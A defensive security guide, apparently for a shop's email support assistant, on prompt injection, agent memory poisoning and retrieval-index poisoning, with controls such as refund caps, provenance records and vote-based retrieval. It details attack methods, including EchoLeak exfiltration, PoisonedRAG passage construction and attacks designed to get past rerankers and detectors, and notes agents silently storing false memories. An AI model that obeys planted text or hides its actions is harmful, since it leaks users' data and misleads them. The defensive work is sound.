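| Design decision | What went wrong | Control that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot searched outside email together with internal files | Planted text entered the same context window as private data | Keep outside email out of tasks that read internal files |
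| A classifier screened for injections | It missed text worded as an ordinary business request | No filter is dependable here |
| Copilot could read whatever the employee could | Sensitive data was within reach of the planted text | Limit access to what the task needs |
| A filter removed links from the answer | It didn't recognise another way of writing a link | Discard every web address the model writes |
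| The user's software loaded images automatically | Data could leave without a click | Load no outside images |
| The allow-list included a Microsoft service that fetches other addresses | The service passed the request to the attacker | Allow no service that forwards requests |
| The model chose whether to mention its sources | The email told it to leave the email out | Have software list every source |

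Blocking images would have stopped the zero-click version but not one that relied on a clickable link. A list of sources wouldn't have stopped the leak, although it might have helped the employee notice that an outsider's email had influenced the answer. Keeping outside email apart from internal files is the strongest of these controls, but it reduces Copilot's usefulness the most, because people use it partly to search both at once.

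Reddy and Gujral also recommend putting labels around outside text and telling the model not to follow any instructions between the labels. This is a form of spotlighting, so it can't replace real separation.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers by May, and the details became public in June. EchoLeak worked on a product that thousands of businesses used, and Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, but they report no evidence that anyone used it against a customer. Its severity is also uncertain. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 on the CVSS scale and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

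The same paper describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent made the outgoing request from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring could have missed it. A firewall in the shop's office wouldn't stop a request made by the model's host either. If the host offers built-in browsing, the team should either turn it off or ask who controls its destinations and whether the shop can see the logs.

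More zero-click attacks on Copilot appeared after EchoLeak was fixed. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reports three that steal data, published in December 2026 under the name ReLeak.

### Memory and configuration that outlast the session

An injection is worse if the application stores it. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. The attacks ranged from hijacking a browser assistant to poisoning an agent's memory.

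*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, tested memory poisoning by sending personal assistants a single hostile email each. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored a false memory without mentioning it and acted on it in a later session. When agents checked email in the background, attacks succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw, an open-source agent running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on Anthropic's agent kit running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have replaced both, so the rates may be lower today. Data Sentinel, one of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues defeated, missed 92% of the hostile emails.

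The researchers also tried asking the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw, when a user had asked it to read the mail, the share of attempts that stayed hidden fell from 82% to 7%. But the agent still stored the false memory in 68% of cases, down from 95%. The report is useful if somebody reads it and deletes the memory. For the shop, which handles 2,000 emails a day, it makes more sense to have ordinary software record every write, since that doesn't depend on the model reporting accurately.

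Attackers may be able to poison an agent's memory without a hidden instruction. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites work in which users with no special privileges did this just by sending the agent queries. A customer of the shop, for example, could mention in several friendly emails that the manager always approves their refunds.

Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *ZoneClaw* that the underlying mistake is to give stored text authority just because the agent has stored it. They put a harmless but unrequested writing habit into an agent's memory, and it appeared in 14 of 30 later tasks. It appeared in none when the user's instructions overrode it, but a user would have to foresee each unwanted habit to write such instructions.

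Their system, ZoneClaw, divides memory into zones instead. One part of the agent reads outside content and records claims and their sources in an untrusted zone. The parts that plan and act never read that zone. A gatekeeper can move a claim into trusted memory only after checking it against the user's policy and facts that are already trusted. In one test, an attacker tried to get the agent to copy an outsider on future emails. Without a defence, the user's later task usually succeeded as well, so nothing looked wrong.

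Across four models, attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials with ordinary memory and 6 of 480 with ZoneClaw, which still completed the user's task in 458. Two attacks designed to get around the defence also failed in all 30 trials, though these covered only one task and one model. Without the check against trusted facts, the gatekeeper let the attacker's claim through in 46 of 60 trials, although later steps happened to stop most of those attacks. The gatekeeper is a language model, so these results don't guarantee protection.

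The shop has a simpler job than a personal assistant and can use stricter rules:

- Writing: the model can fill in only a few fixed fields, such as the customer's preferred language or the type of complaint. Facts about past refunds come from the payment system.
- Labelling: software attaches the source email's number, its author and its date. The note keeps the email's untrusted label, so it can't authorise anything.
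- Expiry: each note disappears 90 days after the original email. If the model copies an old note into a new one, the new note keeps the old date, because otherwise a planted claim could renew itself forever.

When staff identify a hostile email, they can then delete every note that came from it.

Configuration deserves stricter protection than memory, because an agent is supposed to obey it. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* that a single phishing link could create a malicious agent in that tool. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026), also from July, reports that one edit permission in Google's AI platform was enough for a compromised agent to take over every other agent in its project. The shop should treat permission to edit an agent as permission to do everything that agent can do, and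 no agent should have edit permission.

Instruction files are another form of configuration. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a file planted in a customer's Downloads folder that told AI coding agents to install malware. The company says that just visiting a website can put such a file there. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, points out that the company couldn't determine how this file had arrived and that it stopped the agent before any code ran. The shop's application should load its instructions only from a location that developers control and the running assistant can't write to.

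A warning in those instructions can help too. Researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL found that harmful text could spread from agent to agent through stored prompt files, and that a one-paragraph warning cut the spread to nearly zero, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). Adding a warning takes so little effort that it is worth doing, but it still depends on the model following an instruction.

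### What a human approver can catch

Human approval makes sense for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as large refunds, if there are few enough for someone to think about each one. Looking up a delivery date doesn't need approval because the permission check already limits the damage.

The reviewer needs to see what will happen, with the details taken from the shop's records. For a refund, that means the order, the amount, the card, the customer's recent refunds and the original email. A summary written by the model isn't enough, because the email may have influenced it. After approval, the software must run exactly the call the reviewer saw, and a change to any value voids the approval.

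Attackers can also bypass an approval. Constantin describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which never checked that a user's click was real. Any other browser extension could forge a click and start one of nine built-in tasks, including ones that read the user's email. If the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, the assistant read the email silently. The shop's payment system should therefore require proof that a signed-in member of staff approved this particular refund.

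Approving a tool once and trusting it afterwards creates a different risk. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a harmless-looking tool later changed its description. The new description caused the agent to misuse a WhatsApp tool the user had already approved and send the user's messages to a stranger. The shop can store a copy of every tool description it has reviewed and refuse to load any tool whose description has changed.

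Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them carefully after seeing too many. There is little evidence on how much it weakens these controls. Microsoft calls human approval potentially very effective but gives no figures for how many bad requests people catch. Meta and Willison warn about careless approval but don't measure it either.

The shop should still take fatigue seriously because of its workload. Reading 2,000 drafts a day at 30 seconds each takes almost 17 hours of staff time. Since nearly every draft will be fine, staff will probably begin to skim. Their review may catch an odd reply, but the shop shouldn't rely on it to stop private data from leaving.

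The shop can measure how often staff approve bad refunds by occasionally putting a fake one in the approval queue, with payment disabled. If staff catch 20 out of 20 fakes, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If they miss five, the queue is too long or the screen doesn't show the information they need.

### Logs that expose failed attempts

If each independent attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of working, the attacker will fail 99 times on average before succeeding. Those failures are the best chance of an early warning, but many applications record only the actions that went ahead.

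Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose recording which documents the system retrieved, where each came from, and a hash of each passage (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does). They also propose checking whether a tool's output has the expected form, since a sentence in a field that should contain a number may be an injection. The proposals are sensible, but in their position paper they don't measure how many attacks these signals would catch.

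For each email, the shop should give every record the same tracking number and store:

- the model version and the source and hash of each piece of text in the context window
- every tool call the model requested, including refused calls and the reason for refusal
- any link, image or other content that the software removed from a draft
- every note written, and which email it came from
- who approved an action and exactly what the screen showed them

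Refused calls and removed web addresses make good alarms because ordinary emails should rarely cause them. An attempt that the model ignores won't trigger either, so the shop should also keep the filter's scores. Those scores need more caution because the filter can flag harmless text. SmarterArticles reports that the security company Check Point saw detections of indirect injection rise about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of all the prompts it observed. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless text would produce about that many detections with no attacks, although false alarms alone wouldn't explain the rise.

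Suppose staff discover a false refund. They can use the tracking number to find the tool call, then the context window, and then the email that caused the refund. They can also search for the same hash in other emails and delete any notes that came from these emails. This works only if the logs are kept longer than the notes. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* explains that hidden text on a web page can become a "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later, so if notes last 90 days, the shop might keep its logs for 180. The logs will contain customers' private data and any planted text, so access needs to be limited, and a model that summarises them should have no tools.

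### The shop's refund limit

Suppose the shop receives 40 valid refund requests on an ordinary day. Thirty are for 60 euros or less and average 35 euros, for a total of 1,050 euros. The other ten average 150 euros. The shop could set these rules in its payment code:

1. The code pays a refund automatically if it is for 60 euros or less and the customer has had no other automatic refund in the past 30 days.
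2. Automatic refunds can total at most 1,500 euros in any 24 hours.
3. All other refunds need staff approval, and approved refunds can total at most 3,000 euros in any 24 hours.
4. A single refund above 500 euros goes to the finance manager, who handles it outside the assistant.

The most the shop can lose through the assistant in a day is therefore:

maximum loss = automatic limit + approved limit = 1,500 + 3,000 = 4,500 euros

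This assumes that every refund is false and that staff approve everything they see. If staff catch every false request, the maximum is 1,500 euros. With the 60-euro limit but no daily total or limit per customer, 2,000 emails could cost up to 120,000 euros. With the limit per customer, using up the automatic total takes at least 25 customer accounts with real orders.

Small details in the code can make this calculation wrong. If the total resets at midnight, an attacker could take 1,500 euros just before and another 1,500 just after, so the code has to add up the payments from the 24 hours before each request. It must also reserve the money before it pays, because otherwise two simultaneous requests could both pass the check and together exceed the limit.

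The total loss also depends on how long an attack goes unnoticed. The office is empty for 63 hours between six o'clock on Friday evening and nine on Monday morning, long enough for an attacker to reach the automatic limit three times and take 4,500 euros. The shop can prevent this by pausing automatic refunds whenever they reach the limit, until someone has checked the log. But an attacker, or just a busy weekend, could then leave honest customers waiting until Monday for their refunds.

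Legitimate demand will sometimes exceed the limit. If small refunds double after Christmas to 2,100 euros a day, about 17 of them will go to staff each day. The shop can raise the limit for January, but a person should make that change in the payment system and set an end date. The assistant should have no credential that allows it to change the limit.

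## Deciding which sources may enter the retrieval index

Refund limits and narrow tools don't stop the assistant from repeating a false statement it found in a document. The team's first protection against such errors is choosing carefully which documents the assistant can retrieve.

It is easy to make this choice by accident. A developer points the indexing software at a website or a shared folder, and from then on anyone who can add a page there can add material to the assistant's answers. A safer default is that nothing enters the index until a named person has approved its source. That person owns the source for as long as it stays in the index, and should be able to answer five questions:

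- Who can write to it, including people who comment, upload files or run the website?
- How soon does a change reach the index, and does anyone see it first?
- Can the team trace each passage to an author?
- Who may read it?
- How does the team remove it, and how long does that take?

The first question usually has more answers than the owner expects. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) distinguishes outsiders, who have to learn how the system works and find a way to get text into it, from insiders, who can skip those steps because they already have access. Some insiders mean no harm, but if someone on the support team copies a paragraph from a supplier's brochure into a help page, the paragraph should keep the supplier's label so that the supplier's claim doesn't look like the shop's own policy.

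Old support replies are a less obvious risk. A shop might index them so that the assistant can reuse good answers, but they often quote customers' emails, so any customer could add text to the index. If staff approved a wrong answer from the model, the assistant could also retrieve it as evidence and repeat the mistake in many later replies.

### What a poisoned document has to do

A poisoned document changes an answer only if the search retrieves it for the attacker's target question and the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG*, and they write a separate piece of text to meet each one.

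Suppose an attacker wants the shop's assistant to answer "How long do I have to return a kettle?" with "90 days". They ask a language model to write a passage of about 30 words that would lead a reader to that answer. They then give the passage and the question to a model, and if it doesn't answer "90 days", they generate another passage. In the experiments, this took fewer than three tries on average. The attacker then puts the question in front of the passage, so the combined text gets a high similarity score when a customer asks that question. The attacker needs no access to the rest of the index or to the shop's model.

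Zou and colleagues tested this attack on three public collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. They chose 100 factual questions for each collection and added five poisoned passages per question. When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively.

The millions of other texts gave little protection because so few of them were about the question. The system retrieved five passages at a time, and on average 89–100% of these were the attacker's, so the model received almost nothing that contradicted them. The experiment shows that five short passages can fill most of the search results, but it provides much less evidence about how a model responds to a mix of true and false passages.

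On the smallest collection, both pieces of text mattered. When the copied question was used alone, the system always retrieved it but gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. With the false passage alone, it gave that answer 69% of the time. On the second collection, the false passage alone produced the attacker's answer every time.

### Whether the early figure holds

Many working systems split documents into chunks, search them by comparing embeddings, and then reorder the results with a reranker, a second model that processes the question together with each candidate passage. A passage that merely resembles the question can rank high in the embedding search but drop after reranking.

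Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that chunking and reranking together cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 88% to 13% with GPT-4o. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested several attacks with a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, and two rerankers. They also added the question to every candidate passage before reranking, so that poisoned passages gained no advantage from already containing it. One of the attacks came from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which limits the attacker to one passage per question.

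| Attack | Success without a reranker | Success with a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Passage containing an instruction to the model | 67% | 2–5% |
| Single-passage attack, first version | 86% | 3–7% |
| Single-passage attack, second version | 85% | 27% |
| PoisonedRAG | 73% | 32–35% |
| False passage without the copied question | 37% | 28–30% |

The rerankers worked best against passages with unnatural additions and least well against plain false statements, which are still relevant answers to the question.

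Both teams then designed attacks for the fuller pipeline. Nie and colleagues wrote poisoned text in which each chunk answered the question by itself, and used public models similar to the target's to adjust the wording. Their attack succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 13% for PoisonedRAG. Yang and colleagues used the direct, confident style that rerankers tend to rank highly, then altered about 1% of the text, character by character. Their attack remained effective with only one poisoned document.

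Adding keyword search to the embedding search has had similar results. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), it reduced one attack's success rate from 38% to zero, but an attack designed for both kinds of search succeeded 20–44% of the time. These methods are worth having because they improve ordinary results and stop old attacks, but they can't be used to decide which documents should be in the index.

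Live web search is harder to attack, because the attacker has to get past a search engine, but it is also riskier for the team, because turning it on in effect admits every website to the index, with no owner and no delay. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, invented 56 harmless false claims about data voids, which are subjects on which the web has little or no information. They published one page for each claim and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims. The planted page appeared in 31% of 504 answers.

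Most of the difference came from which site hosted the page. Pages on a domain more than six years old appeared in 56% of answers, and pages on new sites that the researchers submitted to Google appeared in 29%. Pages on new sites that they left for search engines to discover never appeared. This measure is looser than PoisonedRAG's because it counts any answer that used, cited or merely listed the page. Still, only 27% of the answers that used or cited a planted page included a warning or expressed doubt. A small supplier's new product is close to a data void, and a recall notice resembles breaking news, which was the type of claim that succeeded most often.

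An attacker may be able to plant text on a user-written page instead of setting up a website. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that agents that write research reports keep returning to the same few Reddit threads and Wikipedia pages, even when users ask different questions. The researchers tested three open-source agents by altering the search results they received, without changing the real web. When the search returned a result with 13 extra words promoting an invented product or business, 38–51% of the reports mentioned that product or business. Removing all user-written pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse.

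In Chen, Ren and colleagues' *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), the false page always appeared at the top of the search results. Even so, the share of attacks that led a model to recommend what the attacker was promoting ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31% for Gemini 3 Flash, across 13 models. The main attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini less than 1% of the time, but in a separate task it and GPT-5.5 accepted invented add-ons for AI agents in 17 of 18 cases. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, rejected the genuine agent OpenClaw in eight of ten cases with no attack.

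An attacker who prepares for the pipeline can therefore still reach the early figure of about 90%, at least with the models Nie and colleagues used, which date from 2025 or earlier. That figure is a poor forecast for current models that also read genuine pages. For its own threat model, the shop should consider how much true text the model would read alongside the poisoned text. Several help pages may state the returns period, but the only page about a new kettle may be one that the supplier controls.

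### False statements and hidden instructions

Chen and colleagues also compared ways of manipulating a page. Some used text that a browser doesn't display, while others used visible text that was false.

| Manipulation | Average success, 13 models | Most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to the model | 0.3% | 2% |
| Hidden false statement | 2% | 18% |
| False search summary above a neutral page | 1% | 5% |
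| One page posing as an authority | 14% | 27% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 25% | 73% |
| A false authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37% | 75% |

A filter that looks for instructions would have missed the three most effective attacks, though it would have caught one that almost never worked. Hidden instructions are still a risk because the attacks tested were fixed examples rather than adaptive ones, and a single success could trigger a tool call.

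False content is harder to filter, because a false returns period looks just like a true one. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) suspected that filters reported to detect poisoned passages almost perfectly were detecting how researchers had built the test passages. They rebuilt one published filter, RAGuard, and ran it on PoisonedRAG's passages, where it missed 19%. When they deleted only the copied question from the front of each passage, it missed 76%. The search still retrieved 93% of the shortened passages, so an attacker would lose little by leaving the question out.

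The filter also rejected about 10% of clean documents across four collections. Of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 gave no false-positive rate (the share of clean documents rejected) for the setting their filters would actually use. At least eight had tested on poison containing the copied question, and another five on poison that stood out by its length or repetition. A supplier who offers a poison detector should be able to say how it performs on poison without such clues, and how many clean documents it rejects.

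### Checks before a document enters

An allow-list names the only sources that software may index. Each entry should be specific, such as the product section of one supplier's website, because a whole domain can include a forum or a page where anyone can upload a file. The address should come from the supplier's contract, not from a search. In *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, Landymore (2026) reports a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about roughly 151 brands. Risky sites, including imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, and smaller brands were the most affected. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes chatbots sending people to fake call centres for airlines and banks. The shop should therefore take suppliers' phone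 numbers from a list that staff maintain, never from retrieved text.

A provenance record shows where a passage came from and how it reached the index. It should include the source's address, the author or account, the time of collection, the person who approved the source, a hash of the original and the version of the software that extracted and split the text. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* recommends such records for training data, so that a developer who discovers a compromise can identify what it affected. They are useful for an index for the same reason. If the shop learns that someone broke into a supplier's website on 3 May, it can find every passage collected from the site since then.

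The primer also suggests cryptographic signatures that reveal tampering. The shop's editing system could sign each approved help page with a key that the agency running the public website doesn't hold. The indexing software would then refuse any page changed after approval. A signature doesn't show that the text is true. Few suppliers are likely to sign their pages, and an encrypted connection to a supplier's website confirms only that a page came from that domain, which offers no protection if an intruder controls the site.

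Removing invisible text mainly helps by letting a reviewer see what the model will see. Chen and colleagues hid their text in zero-width characters, sections hidden by the page's styling, labels for screen readers, hidden form fields and comments in the page's code. The indexing software can open each page as a browser would and keep only the text that appears on the screen, dropping any that is too small or faint to read. For a PDF, it can compare the stored text with the text that character recognition finds in an image of the page. These filters can also remove legitimate content, because screen-reader labels can contain real product information and languages such as Persian use a zero-width character in ordinary spelling.

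A holding period delays a changed page from entering the index, so that the site's owner or readers have time to notice vandalism. But if the software always collects pages at 2:00 a.m., an attacker can change a page at 1:55 and restore it ten minutes later. The software should therefore collect a changed page again at random times and accept it only if the new text is still there. Holding periods also delay corrections, and they don't stop false text that nobody notices. For sources that anyone can edit and where errors could do serious harm, reviewing every change by hand is better if there are few enough changes for someone to read.

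Some poisoned content will get in anyway, so the team needs a way to restore an earlier version of the index. The simplest way is to save the index as numbered, read-only snapshots and have the application read the one specified in a setting. The team can then restore yesterday's index by changing that setting. Each snapshot has to include the embeddings as well as the text, because embeddings from a newer model aren't comparable with the old ones.

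A rollback can also undo good changes. If the shop returns to last Tuesday's snapshot, it may bring back a page it withdrew on Wednesday because it contained a customer's address. The software should keep a separate list of deletions and apply it to every snapshot it restores. A rollback also doesn't help if the poisoned content is older than the oldest snapshot. When the team knows which source was responsible, deleting everything from that source is usually quicker and less disruptive than a rollback.

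### Checking access before the search

A customer might not have permission to read a document, even if it is accurate. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists control over who may retrieve what as a layer of defence separate from provenance.

Suppose the shop puts its order records in the index, and 200 customers, including Ana, have bought the same kettle. When Ana asks about her broken kettle, all 200 records match about equally well. If the software retrieves the top five and only then removes the ones Ana may not read, her own order has a 5 in 200 chance of being in the top five, so she gets no result about 97.5% of the time.

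The security problems are worse. By the time the software filters the results, other customers' records may already have passed through the reranker and into the logs. The number of results removed also shows that similar records exist. If a team instead puts all the passages in the context window and tells the model to use only Ana's, a single successful injection could expose the rest.

If the system checks access first, it compares the question only with passages the signed-in person may read. As with tool calls, that person's identity must come from their credential. The permissions must also be current. If the index copies them once a night, an employee who loses access to a document at nine in the morning can still retrieve passages from it until the next copy. A second check with the original system, just before the passages enter the context window, prevents this.

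The same problems occur on a larger scale when one index serves several customers. A company that hosts support software for many shops might store all their documents together and label each passage with the shop it belongs to. Every search must then filter by the right label. A developer who forgets the filter in one new feature, such as a box of similar questions, exposes every shop's documents and lets one shop's poisoned page into another's answers. A cache that stores answers by question alone can cause the same problems, because it may answer "What is your returns period?" at one shop with another shop's period.

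Keyword search gives rare words more weight, and it may measure rarity across the whole index. One shop's documents can then change another shop's rankings, and a patient user might be able to work out whether a particular word appears in someone else's files.

A separate index for each shop costs more to run but makes a forgotten label harmless. If the host insists on a shared index, the database itself should add the label from the shop's credential, so that no feature can leave it out. The shop can ask the host to test this at every release by putting a unique made-up sentence in each client's documents and checking that searches from all the other clients' accounts don't find it.

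### Rules for the assistant's three sources

The shop's three kinds of document need different rules, and one of them shouldn't be in the index at all.

| Source | Owner | How a change gets in | What the assistant may use it for | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help pages | Head of support | A second member of staff approves it, and the software indexes it within an hour | Shop policy | Withdraw the page or restore the last approved version |
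| Order records | Head of operations | Never enters the index | The signed-in customer's own order | Delete it in the order system |
| Supplier websites | Purchasing manager | Three-day hold, or review for sensitive subjects | Facts about that supplier's products, with the supplier named | Delete every passage from that supplier |

Help pages and supplier pages belong in separate collections, and the software should choose which one to search based on the type of question. If it searches only the help pages for policy questions, a supplier's page about refunds can't compete with the shop's own, as it did in the earlier similarity example.

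Order records stay out of the index because ordinary software can fetch the right one after the customer signs in, as in the refund program. This avoids the access problem and gives the assistant the current delivery status, which a nightly index wouldn't always have.

The supplier collection takes the most work. The software leaves out reviews and questions from shoppers. This hurts the shop less than it hurt the research agents, because a support reply rarely needs a shopper's opinion of a product. Ordinary changes enter the index after three days if they are still on the page. Changes that mention safety, recalls or compensation go to the purchasing manager the same morning. If 20 pages change on a typical night and four of them mention those subjects, reading those four might take ten minutes.

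While a safety change waits for review, the software should also withdraw the old page and send questions about that product to staff. Otherwise the assistant could keep telling customers that a kettle is safe after its supplier has recalled it. An intruder could take a product page out of use by posting a false recall, but that nuisance is less serious than missing a real recall, which could injure someone. A simple word search will miss some safety changes, so the shop should still ask suppliers to report recalls directly.

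The purchasing manager should confirm every few months that each supplier is still in business and still owns its website. Scammers relaunch the websites of defunct brands, and an allow-list entry doesn't expire by itself.

Before launch, the shop can test all this with a harmless fake product page. Someone adds a page about a nonexistent kettle to the supplier collection, asks the assistant about it in a few test emails, and then tells the team only that one product page is false. The team has to find the page, remove it and list every draft that used it. If the kettle appears in an answer the next day, the application is keeping a copy of its documents that nobody has listed.

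## Answering safely when some retrieved documents are false

Suppose a false supplier page has passed every check and entered the index. The assistant retrieves it along with nine genuine passages, and the model has to answer from all ten. The team needs to decide how many false passages the assistant should be able to retrieve and still answer correctly, and what it should do when its sources disagree.

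An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved passages in one context window, where a single false passage may be enough to produce a wrong answer. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on three sets of questions, with one passage made with the PoisonedRAG attack among ten. The models gave the attacker's answer 32–61% of the time. A passage can also discredit the others in the same context. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that leads the model to treat the correct answer as outdated and a false one as the latest.

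### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers the question once for each passage, without seeing the others, and replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. A fixed rule then combines the answers. As in the map-reduce pattern, a hostile passage can affect only the answer based on it.

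The simplest rule is a vote among the retrieved passages. Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a kettle. Four of the ten retrieved passages give the true period, 30 days, and the other six don't mention it. An attacker then adds passages that say 90 days, and these replace some of the six.

| Poisoned passages | Votes for 30 days | Votes for 90 days | "I don't know" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
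| 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 30 days |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 30 days |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Tie |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 90 days |

A poisoned passage that calls every other page outdated still gets only one vote.

Voting requires software that can tell when two answers match, which is hard if one is "30 days" and the other is "a month". For free text, RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It discards the rare keywords and asks the model to answer from the rest, without the passages. In the published settings for short answers, a keyword is kept if it appears in at least three answers or at least a fifth of the answers that weren't "I don't know", whichever is fewer. With four true and two poisoned passages, the threshold is a fifth of six, or 1.2, so "30", with four votes, and "90", with two, are both kept. The model then receives them in alphabetical order, without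 the counts. For a fact as simple as a returns period, the shop should have the model return a number and count the votes in ordinary code.

Another version of RobustRAG combines the separate runs one token at a time. It adds each candidate token's probabilities across the runs and picks the token with the highest total. One passage can add at most 1 to any total. This version preserves more detail, but it needs access to the model's probabilities, which the shop's model host may not provide.

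### What the certificate guarantees

Xiang and colleagues call RobustRAG certifiably robust because they can prove, for some questions, that a limited number of injected passages cannot make the answer wrong. For a vote, the condition is:

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > number of injected passages

The votes here come only from the genuine passages that remain after the injection. In the kettle example the lead is 4 − 0, so the answer is safe against up to three injected passages, whatever their content or rank. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Unlike an attack success rate, it doesn't depend on how good the tested attacks were.

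The main results are for one injected passage in ten. Xiang and colleagues certified correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions, but only 26–38% of short-answer questions. The defence may still work on the remaining questions, but there is no proof that it will. When the researchers ran actual attacks, at most 15% succeeded. Certified accuracy falls as the number of injected passages rises and reaches zero at five in ten. A supplier who advertises "certified" retrieval should therefore say how many injected passages the certificate covers and for what share of questions.

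The shop can't compute this certificate for a live email, because the calculation needs the correct answer and a set of passages known to be genuine. But it can use similar arithmetic if it assumes that at most one retrieved passage is bad and requires the winning answer to lead by at least two votes. The winner would still be ahead after losing one vote, so it must also lead among the genuine passages. This rule accepts the 4–2 result and sends the 5–4 result to staff, which prevents a wrong answer. It doesn't help if all the genuine passages are out of date.

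RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system in its developers' tests. Quan and colleagues measured a larger gap on one set of questions, 3.15 seconds compared with 0.49 seconds. RobustRAG's effect on accuracy depends on the question. With no attack, Mistral-7B answered 71% of short questions about current news correctly with RobustRAG's keyword version and 69% without it. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, Quan and colleagues found that RobustRAG lowered the same model's accuracy from 73% to 57%.

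### Looking for contradictions and weighing sources

*ReliabilityRAG*, by Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), uses a separate answer from each passage to choose which passages to keep, instead of writing the final reply from keywords. A small second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions. Software then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked passages in a tie. The main model writes the reply from that whole set.

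ReliabilityRAG works much better than RobustRAG for long answers. On a biography-writing task with GPT-4o-mini and no attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80 out of 100, compared with 81 for an undefended system and 61 for RobustRAG. It also did better when attackers controlled four of ten passages. Mistral-7B then answered about 52% of news questions correctly with ReliabilityRAG and 26% with RobustRAG, in a test where the researchers had made sure that every genuine passage contained the answer.

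With 50 passages, comparing every possible set takes too long, so Shen and colleagues draw 20 pairs at random, favouring passages with more weight. If poisoned passages hold 10% of the total weight, the chance that a pair contains no poisoned passage is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The chance that most of the 20 pairs contain a poisoned passage is then at most about 2%.

The result depends heavily on which passages get the most weight. In tests where weight followed search rank, a malicious passage reached the final set for 61% of questions when it ranked first, but for only 0.8% when it ranked fiftieth. An adaptive attack made the model answer "A or B", where A was true and B was false, because the contradiction checker rarely flags such an answer. The attack raised the 61% figure to 72%, but accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose A when it wrote the reply. This was only one adaptive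 attack on one small model, so the result doesn't show that other attacks would fail.

Search rank is a reasonable sign of reliability on the web because search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation. In the shop's own index, rank mostly measures similarity to the question, which an attacker can fake, so the shop should weight each source by who owns it. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) found that models often trust less credible sources too much when evidence conflicts, and that giving them background on each source improved their answers. Labels such as "shop policy" and "supplier's claim" are worth adding, but code should enforce the order of precedence where it can.

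RAGSentinel looks for passages that affect a model differently from the rest. A separate encoder, such as an embedding model, processes the question alone and then with each passage in turn. The software measures how each passage changes the encoder's internal activity, subtracts the average change, and removes the outliers. The table shows Quan and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B on HotpotQA. In the attack tests, one passage in ten came from PoisonedRAG.

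| Method | Accuracy with no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73% | 60% |
| InstructRAG, which has the model reason about which passages to use | 71% | 52% |
| AstuteRAG and TrustRAG, which draw on the model's own knowledge | 68% each | 17% each |
| RobustRAG | 57% | 30% |
| RAGSentinel | 68% | 9% |

RobustRAG is poorly suited to these questions, but on MS-MARCO, a set of ordinary search queries, it had the lowest attack success rate, at 3%, and answered 87% of queries correctly when there was no attack. RAGSentinel is also limited, because the attacker's answers outnumbered the correct ones once four or more of the ten passages were poisoned.

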